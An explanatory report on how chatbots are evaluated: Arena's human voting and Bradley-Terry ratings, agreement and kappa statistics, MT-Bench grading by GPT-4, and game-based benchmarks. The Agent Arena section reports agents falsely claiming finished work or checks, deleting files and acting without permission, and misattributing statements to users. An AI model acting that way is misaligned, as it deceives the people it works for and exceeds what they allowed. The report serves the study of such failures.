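# Human and automatic judging of chatbots and game-playing language models: cost, consistency and control of difficulty

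## The parts of an evaluation and who can fill them

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to write replies to prompts. A chatbot is a language model trained further to hold a conversation. Developers, customers and researchers usually find out which models are good at what by using a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers that a program marks. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, attribute the popularity of benchmarks partly to their being cheap and repeatable. They also note that the questions are not open-ended, and that copies of them can end up in the text that models learn from, a problem known as contamination. Many requests that people make of chatbots, such as one for a travel blog post about Hawaii, also have no answer key.

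Four systems show the range of ways researchers have tried to get around this. Arena, a public website earlier called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, lets visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 fixed questions, and studied how well a strong language model can grade the answers. For *GameArena* (2024), Hu, Li and colleagues paid people to play three guessing games against models. Kaggle Game Arena, described in *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), has models play chess, poker and the party game Werewolf against one another. Despite their similar names, GameArena and Kaggle Game Arena are separate projects.

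### Four roles

Each of these systems needs someone or something to do four jobs: set the task, interact with the model while it works, judge the result, and combine the verdicts into a score.

Earlier classifications used fewer parts. *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the May blog post in which LMSYS, Arena's founding research group, presented the site, compared evaluation methods by the source of the questions, the evaluator and the metric. Chiang and colleagues sort benchmarks by whether the questions are static or live, and whether they measure against a known right answer or human preference. Neither scheme includes the party the model talks to or plays against. This hardly matters for a fixed exam, but it matters a great deal in a game, because the opponent's moves determine which problem the model faces next.

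A person, a model or a program can set the task. Arena's visitors type whatever they like, and Zheng and colleagues wrote their 80 questions by hand. In an evaluation of the chatbot Vicuna included in the LMSYS comparison, GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, generated the questions. *A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation* (Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues, 2025) presents clembench, a collection of word games and puzzles for language models. Each game comes with a program that generates tasks by drawing target words from a list or building new puzzles.

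Interaction with the model can be minimal. In MT-Bench, a program sends a question, collects the answer and sends a follow-up that is the same whatever the model answered. In GameArena, a human player interacts with the model, and the player's replies shape the task as it runs. In Kaggle Game Arena, other models take this role.

The judge may be a human rater, an LLM judge or a program. A human rater reads or uses the output, then scores it or states a preference. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade or compare other models' answers. Games use two kinds of judging program. A monitor flags specified events during the interaction, such as a player saying a forbidden word. A game master passes messages between the players, enforces the rules and computes the result.

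Scoring is arithmetic, which a person or a language model could do, but all four systems use a program. Arena has published the code that computes its leaderboards. People still choose the formula, and two formulas can rank the same models differently.

| System | Sets the task | Interacts with the model | Judges the result | Turns verdicts into a score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Visitor, with any prompt | The same visitor | The same visitor, as human rater | Program: Bradley-Terry rating |
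| MT-Bench | Researchers, with 80 fixed two-turn questions | Program that sends the questions | LLM judge | Program: average grade on a scale of 10 |
| GameArena | Researchers fix the rules; the player picks the secret in two games of three | Paid human player | The human player in two games, a keyword monitor in the third | Program: win rate and number of rounds |
| Kaggle Game Arena | Researchers choose the game and its rules | Other models | Game master | Program: a different measure for each game |

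One person can fill several roles. An Arena visitor fills three, which makes the site easy to use but gives its operators little control over what it tests. In two of GameArena's games, the model's opponent also reports who won.

Changing who fills a role changes what an evaluation is good for. It affects how much money and human time, and how many model calls, each verdict requires. It also affects how often the verdict stays the same when the rater, the order of the answers or the run changes. Finally, it affects how far the designers can set the difficulty and keep the test hard enough as models improve. A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them.

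Schlangen and colleagues say that tests with reference answers give evaluators control over the task, while user voting is realistic because visitors bring their own purposes. They argue that games between models combine some of the strengths of both. Because they also build such games, their argument needs checking against independent evidence.

### Three ways to reach a verdict

In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees one prompt with two answers and decides which is better, usually with the option of a tie. Visitors to Arena can choose the first answer, the second, a tie, or both bad. Chiang and colleagues chose comparison over marks because they saw no way to get a large crowd of strangers to follow one grading standard. People who would give the same answer different marks may still agree on which of two answers they prefer.

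An LLM judge can do the same work. In their default prompt, Zheng and colleagues tell the judge to be impartial, to weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and creativity, and to disregard the order and length of the answers. The judge writes a short explanation, then gives its verdict as a letter that stands for the first assistant, the second assistant or a tie. Experiments are needed to check whether a model follows the instruction to disregard length.

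The number of possible pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of models. With $n$ models there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, which is 45 for ten models and 1,225 for fifty.

In single-answer grading, the judge sees one answer and gives it a mark, from 1 to 10 in MT-Bench, so fifty models need only fifty marks per question. Comparing the marks of two answers also gives a pairwise verdict. Zheng and colleagues warn that marks may miss small differences between two good answers and are likely to change more than direct comparisons do when a different model is the judge. For questions with a definite solution, such as mathematics problems, the judge can also be given a reference answer in either format.

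In rule-based scoring, a program compares the output with a stored answer or checks it against a condition written in advance, so the score doesn't depend on a judge's taste. This works for multiple-choice questions but works poorly for open-ended requests. Older programs measure how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, but Zheng and colleagues consider them ineffective for open-ended questions. Two good blog posts about Hawaii, for example, may share few words.

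Games avoid this difficulty because their rules define success without a reference answer. In clembench's version of Taboo, one player must get the other to guess a word, such as "ugly", without using it or a few related words. Many different clues could work, and no one has to list them in advance. The program only has to look for forbidden words and check the guess. Designers still make choices in writing the rules. In Kaggle Game Arena's chess, a model that keeps proposing illegal moves loses the game, so the result depends on knowledge of the rules as well as strategy.

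### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

When judging involves taste, the simplest measure of how closely two judges' tastes match is agreement, the proportion of cases in which they give the same verdict. For many judges, Zheng and colleagues define agreement as the probability that two different judges, picked at random, give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question.

Under this definition, an LLM judge can agree with people more often than people agree with one another, simply by siding with the majority. Suppose three people vote on a pair of answers, two for A and one for B. Only one of the three possible pairs of voters agrees, so agreement among the people is one third. An LLM judge that votes for A agrees with two of the three people, so its agreement with them is two thirds.

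Agreement rates also need to be compared with chance. Two judges who pick at random between two options agree half the time, but only a third of the time if a tie is a third option. A study that excludes ties will therefore tend to report higher agreement, even if its judges are no more consistent.

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement that chance alone would produce, then

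$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. In an invented example, a human rater and an LLM judge compare the answers of models X and Y to the same 100 prompts, without ties. Both choose X on 70 prompts and Y on 10. The human chooses X and the judge Y on another 10, and the reverse happens on the last 10. They agree on 80 prompts, so $p_o$ is 0.80.

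But each of them chose X 80 times out of 100. Two raters who each picked X at random 80% of the time would both pick X with probability $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$ and both pick Y with probability $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$, so $p_e$ is 0.68. Kappa is then $(0.80 - 0.68)/(1 - 0.68)$, or about 0.38.

A program that picked X every time without reading anything would still agree with the human rater on 80 prompts, so its raw agreement would be the same as the original judge's. Chance agreement would also be 0.80, which makes kappa 0. But kappa also depends on how evenly the raters' choices are split between X and Y. If both raters had chosen X and Y equally often, 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6. This makes kappas from different sets of questions hard to compare.

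### From pairwise results to a rating

A list of pairwise verdicts is not yet a ranking, especially if some models have never met. The standard remedy is the Bradley-Terry model, which *AutoEval Done Right* (2024) traces to work by Zermelo in 1929 and by Bradley and Terry in 1952. It gives each model one number for its strength, written $\xi$, and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their numbers:

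$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\xi_B - \xi_A}}$$

Two models of equal strength each have a one-half probability of winning. A program then searches for the strengths that make the recorded results most probable. Models that were never matched directly can be compared through shared opponents.

Leaderboards usually stretch these strengths onto the Elo scale, familiar from chess. On that scale, as Moondra, Lanka and colleagues note in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), a gap of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1. With ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$ the formula becomes

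$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

For a lead of 35 points, the exponent is $-35/400$, or $-0.0875$; ten to that power is about 0.82; and $1/1.82$ is about 0.55. The higher-rated model should therefore win about 55 times in 100, so a lead that looks solid on a leaderboard can be only a slight edge in any single comparison. Conversely, if two models meet 100 times and one wins 55, the fitted gap between them is 35 points. A tie usually counts as half a win for each side, so 50 wins, 40 losses and 10 ties give the same gap.

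Only the differences between ratings are meaningful, because adding 500 to every rating changes no prediction. Each leaderboard has its own starting point. Kaggle Game Arena, for example, sets its weakest chess model to 0, so a rating of 1,300 there can't be compared with a rating of 1,300 on Arena.

The Elo scale is also distinct from the Elo method, which adjusts a player's rating after every game and so gives recent games more weight. Arena began with that method but later switched to Bradley-Terry. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (December 2023) explains that most language models, unlike chess players, stay the same after release, so the order of the games should not matter, though according to the post companies sometimes alter a hosted model without notice. Arena's *FAQ* adds that Bradley-Terry is quick to compute and can include other factors, such as the style of an answer.

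Describing each model's strength with a single number is a strong assumption. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, no set of strengths can reproduce the pattern. If the three results are equally lopsided, the three fitted strengths are equal and predict even odds for every match. Voters with opposite tastes cause a similar problem, because their votes cancel out in a single rating.

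### Consistent and still wrong

Consistency is how often a verdict stays the same when the rater, the order of the answers or the run changes. It is attractive because anyone can measure it without knowing the right answer, but for the same reason it cannot establish that a verdict is right. A judge that always prefers the longer answer will give the same verdict in either order and on every run, and will be wrong whenever the shorter answer is better. Two judges with that habit will also have a high kappa. Zheng and colleagues warn that "high consistency may not imply high accuracy" when discussing one of their own remedies, a longer prompt with sample judgments.

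One of their examples shows how such an error can go unnoticed. A puzzle states that oranges cost more than apples but less than bananas, and asks whether bananas therefore cost more than both, which they do. Two chatbots answered that this was false. GPT-4, as judge, rated both answers accurate and chose the one with the clearer explanation, although it solved the puzzle when asked it on its own. Swapping the order of the answers, the usual test of consistency, is of little use here because both are wrong.

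Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues regard human and LLM judges as inherently subjective, and prefer games because a win is a matter of fact. A program that applies the rules of poker correctly will always name the right winner of a hand, but luck decides many hands, so the weaker player can win a short match. A long series of hands establishes who is better at poker, but not whether poker tests the skill the evaluators wanted to measure.

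## Human voters: how Arena ranks chatbots and how steady the votes are

Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and is now a company. Its best-known rankings are still based on visitors' votes.

### From a prompt to a rank

In the site's main mode, Arena picks two models and shows their answers to the visitor's prompt side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation with both models before voting for one of them, a tie or "both are bad". The models' names appear only after the vote, and Arena then picks a new pair. The ranking excludes votes cast after the visitor has seen the names, as well as votes from a separate mode in which visitors choose the two models themselves.

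According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site's rules as of 30 April 2026, public models usually have an equal chance of being picked for a battle, but Arena can raise the chances of new and leading ones. Developers may also enter unreleased models under code names, though every battle must include at least one public model.

Some models therefore collect many more votes than others, which can make the Bradley-Terry method less accurate. University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a test in which researchers fitted several rating systems to part of two collections of votes and checked the results against the rest. Bradley-Terry could be accurate, but only when the models had similar numbers of comparisons. Glicko, a system used in e-sports, gave the most consistent results when the numbers were uneven.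 Arena reweights the votes in the fit so that the ratings don't depend on how often the program drew each pair. This can correct a skewed sample, but a model with few votes still has an uncertain rating.

A model joins the public leaderboard once its rating has settled, which takes at least 1,000 votes and usually more. Each rating has a margin of error, so models whose margins overlap are given a range of possible ranks. On 5 December 2025, LMArena's *Text Arena* had a Google model in first place with 1,491 points, plus or minus 7, after 13,801 votes. An xAI model was second with 1,481 points, also plus or minus 7. The Google model's rank could be first or second, and the xAI model's could be anywhere from first to third. With a gap of 10 points, voters prefer the higher-rated model about 51 times in 100.

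Margins of error grow quickly when votes are scarce. Later that month, a much smaller edition of LMArena's *Text Arena*, with 52,096 votes, put a model in first place that had only 179 votes and could have ranked anywhere from 1 to 38. The top models can be very close even on large boards. On 22 November 2026, Arena ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first for creative writing by 4 points, which corresponds to winning 50.6% of votes against the runner-up.

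Published counts of Arena's votes range from about 1.5 million to 82 million, mostly because they count different things:

| Count | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 82 million votes | Mid-2026 | The whole platform |
| 50 million votes | January 2026 | Text, vision, web development, search, video and images |
| 5.8 million votes, 339 models | April 2026 | The text leaderboard |
| 1.5 million votes, 425 models | November 2026 | Creative writing, one category of the text leaderboard |

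The 82 million comes from Arena's *$100M in eight months*, which also gives more than 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors. The 50 million comes from LMArena, Arena's name at the time, and the April figure from *Chatbot Arena Explained* (2026), a guide by the software vendor Messenger Bot. The platform total probably includes votes that don't count toward any ranking, such as those from visitors who chose the models themselves. In June, Constantin (2026) reported more than 10 million evaluations in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*, which matches none of these counts and possibly confuses votes with monthly visitors. The text leaderboard's own count is the relevant one for judging how precise the text ranking is.

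### How far people agree

Arena's voters are anonymous and unpaid, and nobody checks whether they read both answers. Chiang and colleagues therefore asked experts to rejudge a sample of battles for their 2024 paper. The experts agreed with the original voters in 72% to 83% of cases, only somewhat less often than they agreed with each other (79% to 90%). Zheng and colleagues found similar agreement, just over 80% excluding ties, among the people who compared MT-Bench answers.

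Later platforms collected votes on harder material. *BIGCODEARENA* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version of Arena for programming. It runs the code that both models write and lets visitors try the web pages and games it produces, because people often misjudge code they have only read. It shows both results at the same time so that voters don't favor the faster model. Two experts then judged 470 of the sessions again.

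*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had researchers compare answers to questions about the scientific literature. The first 102 participants had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and took an hour of training. For 400 pairs of answers, a second expert from a closely related field voted independently. The original experts also voted again on pairs they had judged at least two weeks earlier.

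Research proposals may be the hardest material to judge, since nobody yet knows which ideas will work. In *Ideation Arena*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected more than 6,000 comparisons of proposals written by language models. The judges were 105 computer scientists who did not know which system had written which proposal. At least two experts judged each of 3,888 pairs.

| Platform | Whose verdicts | Agreement | Corrected for chance |
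|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeArena | First expert and original voters | 80.4% | kappa 0.61 |
| BigCodeArena | Second expert and original voters | 86.0% | kappa 0.72 |
| SciArena | Two experts | 82% | weighted kappa 0.76 |
| SciArena | One expert, at least two weeks apart | 94% | weighted kappa 0.91 |
| Ideation Arena | Two or more experts, on overall quality | 56.8% | alpha 0.61 |

SciArena's two rows help explain why people disagree. Two experts disagreed in 18% of cases, while one expert disagreed with their own earlier vote in 6%. These rates would be about equal if all experts shared the same opinions and their verdicts only varied at random. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to come from lasting differences in taste or knowledge, although some experts may have remembered their first vote. Agreement also varied by field, from 78% in the humanities and social sciences to 87% in healthcare.

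SciArena also accepts votes from the public, and three of its creators reviewed a sample of them. Of the 133 votes they felt able to judge, they considered 98 clearly reasonable, 23 debatable and 12 wrong.

Ideation Arena reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61, which is higher than its raw agreement even though correcting for chance should lower a score. Krippendorff's alpha is related to Cohen's kappa but works with any number of raters. It can also give partial credit, so that a vote for A and a tie count as a smaller disagreement than a vote for A and a vote for B. The 0.61 must include some partial credit of this kind, so it isn't directly comparable with an ordinary kappa. The raw figure is easier to interpret, and it shows that experts gave the same verdict on a proposal only slightly more than half the time.

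### Why noisy votes can give a steady ranking

Low agreement between individual voters doesn't prevent a stable ranking. Suppose that 55% of all voters would prefer model X to model Y. Two voters picked at random give the same verdict with probability $0.55^2 + 0.45^2$, or 0.505, which is barely better than tossing coins. Yet if $p$ is the share of all voters who prefer X, the share in a sample of $n$ independent votes has a standard error, or typical deviation from $p$, of

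$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.55$, that is about 5 percentage points after 100 votes, so X's lead could easily be luck. After 10,000 votes it is half a point, and X is almost certainly ahead. The voters still disagree as much as before, but their individual quirks have largely canceled out.

Ideation Arena shows the same effect. It recomputed its ranking 200 times, each time leaving out a random half of the experts. The average rank correlation with the full ranking was 0.980, where 1 means the same order. Leaving out one research area at a time gave 0.998. These figures are somewhat inflated because the full ranking includes the votes used in each reduced ranking. Comparing two separate halves of the experts would be a stricter test. The order was also easier to reproduce because the systems were far apart, with more than 100 points between the top four and the seventh. Even with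 a correlation of 0.98, neighboring systems can still swap places.

Averaging only removes errors that differ from voter to voter. Suppose that X and Y are equally good but Y writes longer answers, and that voters like length. If this gives Y 56% of the votes, more votes will only bring the result closer to 56%. Writing $b$ for the gap between the voters' preference $p$ and the share X would get on quality alone, the average squared error is

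$$b^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

Collecting more votes reduces sampling error, but it doesn't correct the error that arises if voters prefer the wrong thing. A very large leaderboard can therefore have tiny margins of error and still rank chatbots several places too high or too low. The margins measure only how well the ranking reflects what voters prefer.

### Length, formatting and other shared tastes

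Shared tastes need a different remedy, which is to measure them and subtract their effect. In August 2024 LMSYS (2024) introduced style control, which adjusts Arena's ratings for four features of an answer: its length and its numbers of headers, bold passages and list items. The method adds these features to the Bradley-Terry formula. If $z_1$ to $z_4$ are the differences between answers A and B on the four features, measured on a standard scale, then

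$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4)}}$$

Each $\gamma$ is a weight that measures how strongly voters respond to a feature. The program estimates the weights and the strengths $\xi$ together. It can separate them because the same model sometimes writes a long answer and sometimes a short one. If a model does better against the same opponents when its answers are longer, the length weight rises. The style-controlled ranking then uses only the strengths, which amounts to predicting which model would win if both answers had the same style.

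Zhao and colleagues compare the length weights found on several platforms: 0.25 on Chatbot Arena, 0.27 on a version for images, 0.33 on one for web search and 0.141 on SciArena. A weight of 0.25 means that if two models are equally strong, the one whose answer is a standard unit longer gets about 56% of the votes. That advantage equals 43 Elo points, the same as the gap between first and eighth place on the text leaderboard in December 2025.

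Some of this advantage may be deserved. Long answers may cover more of what the visitor asked, and a regression on length can't distinguish useful detail from padding, so style control may remove some substance along with the style. Besides correcting for style, SciArena prompted the models to write plain text without markup, then used another language model to clean up the formatting before anyone voted. These steps, along with its more expert voters, may help explain its lower length weight.

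Citations show more clearly that voters' preferences can mislead, because another model can check whether a cited paper supports the claim. On Search Arena, the platform for web search, voters favored answers with more citations almost equally whether the citations supported the claim (a weight of 0.29) or were irrelevant (0.27). The researchers who vote on SciArena rewarded supporting citations (0.155) and penalized irrelevant or contradictory ones (−0.154). More votes from Search Arena's public would not have revealed the problem, but votes from a different group did.

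New biases can appear when the procedure changes. In March 2026 Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles partway through. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that visitors favored the answer on the left in these battles, and that models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term for each bias to the formula, as it had done for style, before counting these votes from May onward.

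This kind of correction works only for features that someone has thought of and can measure. A voter who doesn't know the answer can't easily detect a confident mistake, and correcting for the number of headers doesn't fix that. In July 2026 Arena launched a leaderboard that factors in factual accuracy as well as preference. The same month it introduced AutoEvals, which, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*, rank models using reward models, programs trained on millions of votes to predict what people prefer. These programs save human time, but they are likely to learn the voters' shared biases too.

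### Rising standards

Voters' standards can also change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested this with Arena's public record of votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They kept only battles between frozen models, whose developers had either published the weights or offered a dated version that was not supposed to change. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models. If voters judge the same two frozen models more harshly than before, the models themselves are unlikely to be the cause.

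The analysis gives each pair its own baseline and measures how the verdicts on that pair change from month to month. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. A simpler check without a regression also showed a rise. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, mid-to-late 2023 and 2024, and the share went up in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

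The rise was still 1.57 points a month after controls for language, subject, difficulty and length, and 1.30 for easy, single-question English prompts, which suggests that harder prompts don't fully explain it. It was at least as large (2.12 points) for models with public weights, so it doesn't seem to come only from companies altering how they ran supposedly fixed models. It also continued during periods when the site's design didn't change. Changes in the prompts are still the hardest explanation to rule out, because the public record doesn't include their text. The measured features explain only about 2% of the variation in verdicts within a pair, so they are a limited guide to what the researchers couldn't measure.

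The remaining explanation is that the voters changed. The study couldn't identify individual voters with certainty, but it could follow their network addresses. Votes from the same address became harsher by 1.90 points a month, so new voters don't explain the whole change. Newcomers were harsher too, and the chance of a "both are bad" verdict on the same pair rose by 1.25 points for each month later that they first voted. They had presumably used better models elsewhere by then. The votes can't show whether people had raised their standards or become better at spotting mistakes. The record ends in August 2024.

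The order of the models held up much better. In 2024, which had 92% of the votes, the stronger model of a pair won about two thirds of the decisive votes, with no trend. In 2023 its share had fallen by as much as 9 points, but on few votes. This is good evidence for Chiang and colleagues' choice to have voters compare answers instead of marking them, because people's standards for a good answer seem to change faster than their judgement of which of two answers is better.

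The rating gaps between models are less reliable than their order. Many ratings, including the one in this study, count "both are bad" as half a win for each side. If 64% of votes on a pair are decisive and the stronger model wins two thirds of those, its average score is 0.607, which gives it a lead of 75 points. If the decisive share falls to 50% and nothing else changes, the score drops to 0.583 and the lead to 58 points. The order stays the same, but the weaker model appears to have improved relative to the stronger one.

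Over the same period, the models on Arena improved enough that an average model from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against an average model from May 2023. Voters still rejected both answers about as often at the end (20.6%) as at the beginning (19.4%), so a company that tracked only its users' complaints would have missed most of this progress.

Chen and colleagues also tested a correction for the drift. For each of 18 frozen models, they estimated the drift from battles that didn't involve that model and subtracted it from the model's own results. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19, so a platform can correct for most of the drift if it keeps some old models in circulation.

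### Private testing and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Some of Arena's rules let developers influence their place on the leaderboard. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) criticized Arena for letting a few large companies test many unreleased versions in private and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4. They also found that Arena showed proprietary models more often and retired fewer of them. They estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with public weights had together received 29.7%. This data helps developers train models to please Arena's voters.

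Picking the best of many results raises a score partly through luck. On LMArena's small board of December 2025, a model with 1,111 votes had a margin of plus or minus 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. If a company enters 27 identical copies of a model with that much noise, the best copy will score about two standard errors, or some 21 points, above the true rating. At the top of the leaderboard, this could move a model up several places. Even without this selection, removing a handful of votes was enough to change which model ranked first in a 2026 study by Huang and colleagues, cited by Chen and colleagues.

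The other gain is real but narrow. If the 27 versions differ, the winner may be the one that best suits voters' tastes, including for length or a friendly tone, and it will keep that advantage however many new votes it receives.

Arena replied in 2025 that it invites every developer to submit more models, and that one company's decision to test more often doesn't mean that others are treated unfairly. Its current rules likewise allow all developers to test several versions, within the limits of the system. But if Arena tested a model in secret, it marks the model's score as preliminary until the model has collected enough new votes after release. This is a good way to deal with luck, since a lucky score will tend to fall when new people vote. A developer that shows a model on the leaderboard shortly before release must confirm in writing that the public will get the same one. Arena also publishes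 a list of retired models and, since July 2025, a log of changes to its methods.

Fresh votes don't help against the second kind of gain, and a company can still withdraw an unreleased model before its test is complete. Laboratories with equal permission to test won't use it equally, because a small one can't build dozens of versions. Arena also does business with the companies it ranks. Constantin reports that Arena's paid evaluation service, whose customers include model developers, had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026. A high place on Arena partly reflects how much effort a company has put into pleasing Arena's voters, though none of this shows that the rankings are dishonest.

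### Agent Arena: reading verdicts from people's work

Many people now use models as agents, which plan a job, write files, search the web and run commands. Such jobs can take hours, and few users would do the same one twice just to compare the results. Agent Arena, which Arena launched on 4 June 2026, therefore gives each user a single model, chosen at random, and looks for signs of success in the session record. In one week around the launch, it covered 160,480 tasks in 128,244 sessions. Writing code was the largest category, at 17.5%.

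The leaderboard started with five such signs, or signals, and by November 2026 Arena was using four, with equal weight:

| Signal | How Arena extracts it | Whose judgment it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | The user's last click on "approve" or "disapprove" for a task | The user's |
| Praise versus complaint | Whether messages with explicit praise outnumber explicit complaints | The user's, as expressed in messages |
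| Steerability | Whether the model's replies satisfy the user, with extra weight on repeated corrections | The user's, as shown by the next message |
| Bash reliability | How often a command fails through the model's own fault | An LLM judge's |

The fifth was tool hallucination, which counted attempts to use a tool that doesn't exist. Arena has also had to redefine two of the others. Steerability originally measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out, so a model that made no mistakes got no credit. Since 30 September it has covered every reply that Arena can assess. The command signal at first used simple rules to detect failures and counted how many attempts a model needed to recover. Those rules misclassified correct tests and empty search results as errors and missed some real errors. On 12 October Arena replaced them with an LLM judge. Many models' scores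 shifted as a result, although the models hadn't changed.

Agent Arena doesn't use the Bradley-Terry method, because there are no pairs. It treats the random choice of model as an experiment, much like a medical trial. If $\bar{Y}_m$ is the average result on one signal for sessions with model $m$, and there are $K$ models, the effect of choosing $m$ is

$$\bar{Y}_m - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar{Y}_k$$

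For example, if users approve 70% of one model's tasks and the average across all models is 62%, the model's net improvement on that signal is 8 points. The program also corrects for unequal chances of selection and gives recent sessions more weight. The final score is the average over the signals.

Random assignment matters because people bring very different tasks. If users chose their own model, the best one might attract the hardest work and look worse than it is. Random assignment also offers some protection against rising standards. With clicks and complaints, users judge one model on its own, and that type of judgment drifted on Arena. But if everyone becomes harder to please, the model's average and the overall average both fall, so the difference between them stays roughly the same. The experiment is imperfect, however, because the system may switch to another model when a response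 seems likely to fail and break the session. This probably happens most often with the least reliable models.

Three of the four signals still depend on a human, who is now a user with a job to finish rather than a voter. The user cares about the result and sees how it works in practice, but their verdict depends on what they notice. Arena found that agents sometimes present incomplete work as complete, which it calls bluffing. A user who is deceived may click "approve" and thank the model, which raises two of the signals.

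In October 2026 Arena introduced a separate Alignment Index to catch such cases. It flags agents that falsely claim to have finished, act without permission or attribute to users statements the users never made. The first edition compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions, and Arena reported that even the leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have made checks they hadn't.

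## MT-Bench: fixed questions graded by a model

In MT-Bench, a model answers 80 fixed questions and GPT-4 grades the answers. This requires no human votes, while Arena needs at least a thousand before it ranks a new model. Zheng and colleagues built MT-Bench in 2023, partly because scores on standard exams didn't reflect differences that users noticed. LLaMA-13B, a model with no training in conversation, scored 47.0% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Alpaca-13B, a version of it trained to follow instructions, scored 48.1%. On MT-Bench, they scored 2.61 and 4.53 out of 10.

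### From 80 questions to one score

The researchers wrote ten questions in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extracting information, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science, and the humanities and social sciences. Every question has two turns, and the second builds on the first. One question first asks for the value of $4x^3 - 9x - 14$ at $x = 2$, and then for an $x$ that makes the expression zero. The value at 2 is zero, so a model that keeps track of the conversation already has the second answer. Another question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A.

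In the usual version, GPT-4 marks each answer separately and puts the mark in double square brackets, where a program can find it. If the prompt includes a reference answer, GPT-4 has written it beforehand, without seeing the chatbot's attempt. If $g_{q,1}$ and $g_{q,2}$ are the marks for the two turns of question $q$, the final score is the average of all 160 marks:

$$\frac{1}{160}\sum_{q=1}^{80}\left(g_{q,1} + g_{q,2}\right)$$

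GPT-4 gave itself 8.99, which left little room for later models. GPT-3.5 got 7.94 and Vicuna-13B, the researchers' own chatbot, 6.39.

A high score can come from style as well as ability. Zheng and colleagues trained the small model LLaMA-7B on only 3,000 well-chosen conversations, and its MT-Bench score rose from 2.74 to 5.95. A collection more than 70 times as large gave 6.00. After training on the 3,000 conversations, its MMLU score rose by only about two points, so the model probably learned much more about how a good answer looks than it learned new facts.

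GPT-4 can also compare two models' answers directly. It judges each pair twice, swapping the order of the answers, and a model wins only if GPT-4 prefers its answer both times. If the verdict changes with the order, the result counts as a tie.

### Why both turns go into one prompt

GPT-4 had trouble judging the second turn when it received the two turns in separate prompts. In one case, the user asked for five ideas for turning famous paintings into activities for children, and then for a concrete plan for "your second example". One chatbot's second example was a painting by Salvador Dalí, and it wrote a plan for that painting. The other chatbot's second example was the *Mona Lisa*. GPT-4 took the second example from the wrong chatbot's list and marked the Dalí plan down as irrelevant.

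Zheng and colleagues therefore put both complete conversations in a single prompt, one after the other, and told GPT-4 to focus on the second question. They report that this greatly reduced such mix-ups, but they give no error rate for either design. The judge still grades the first turn separately, without seeing the second.

### How often GPT-4 agreed with people

To check GPT-4's verdicts, Zheng and colleagues collected answers from six models: LLaMA-13B, Alpaca-13B, Vicuna-13B, Claude-v1, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 itself. They recruited 58 human raters, mostly graduate students from more than ten universities. Each rater compared pairs of anonymous answers to at least 20 randomly chosen questions, voting on the first turn and then on the second. The raters read much the same instructions as GPT-4, including a request to use the tie button sparingly. For some questions they could see a reference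 solution.

This produced about 3,000 votes. Hanrui's *mtbench*, a copy of the published data, has 3,355 human votes and 2,400 GPT-4 verdicts, one for each of the 15 pairs of models on each turn of each question.

The raters were well educated, but they worked quickly. They earned $20 for 20 questions, which the researchers equate to about $35 an hour. At that rate, they had about 103 seconds per question to read two conversations and vote twice. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) says the raters had expertise in the topics of their questions, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment.

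The corrected figures in the table use the formula for kappa and the published chance rates, which are 33% with ties and 50% without.

| Who is compared | Turn | With ties | Corrected | Without ties | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a human rater | First | 66% | 0.49 | 85% | 0.70 |
| Two human raters | First | 63% | 0.44 | 81% | 0.62 |
| GPT-4 and a human rater | Second | 66% | 0.49 | 85% | 0.70 |
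| Two human raters | Second | 67% | 0.50 | 82% | 0.64 |

For the first turn without ties, for example, the correction for GPT-4 is $(0.85 - 0.50)/(1 - 0.50) = 0.70$.

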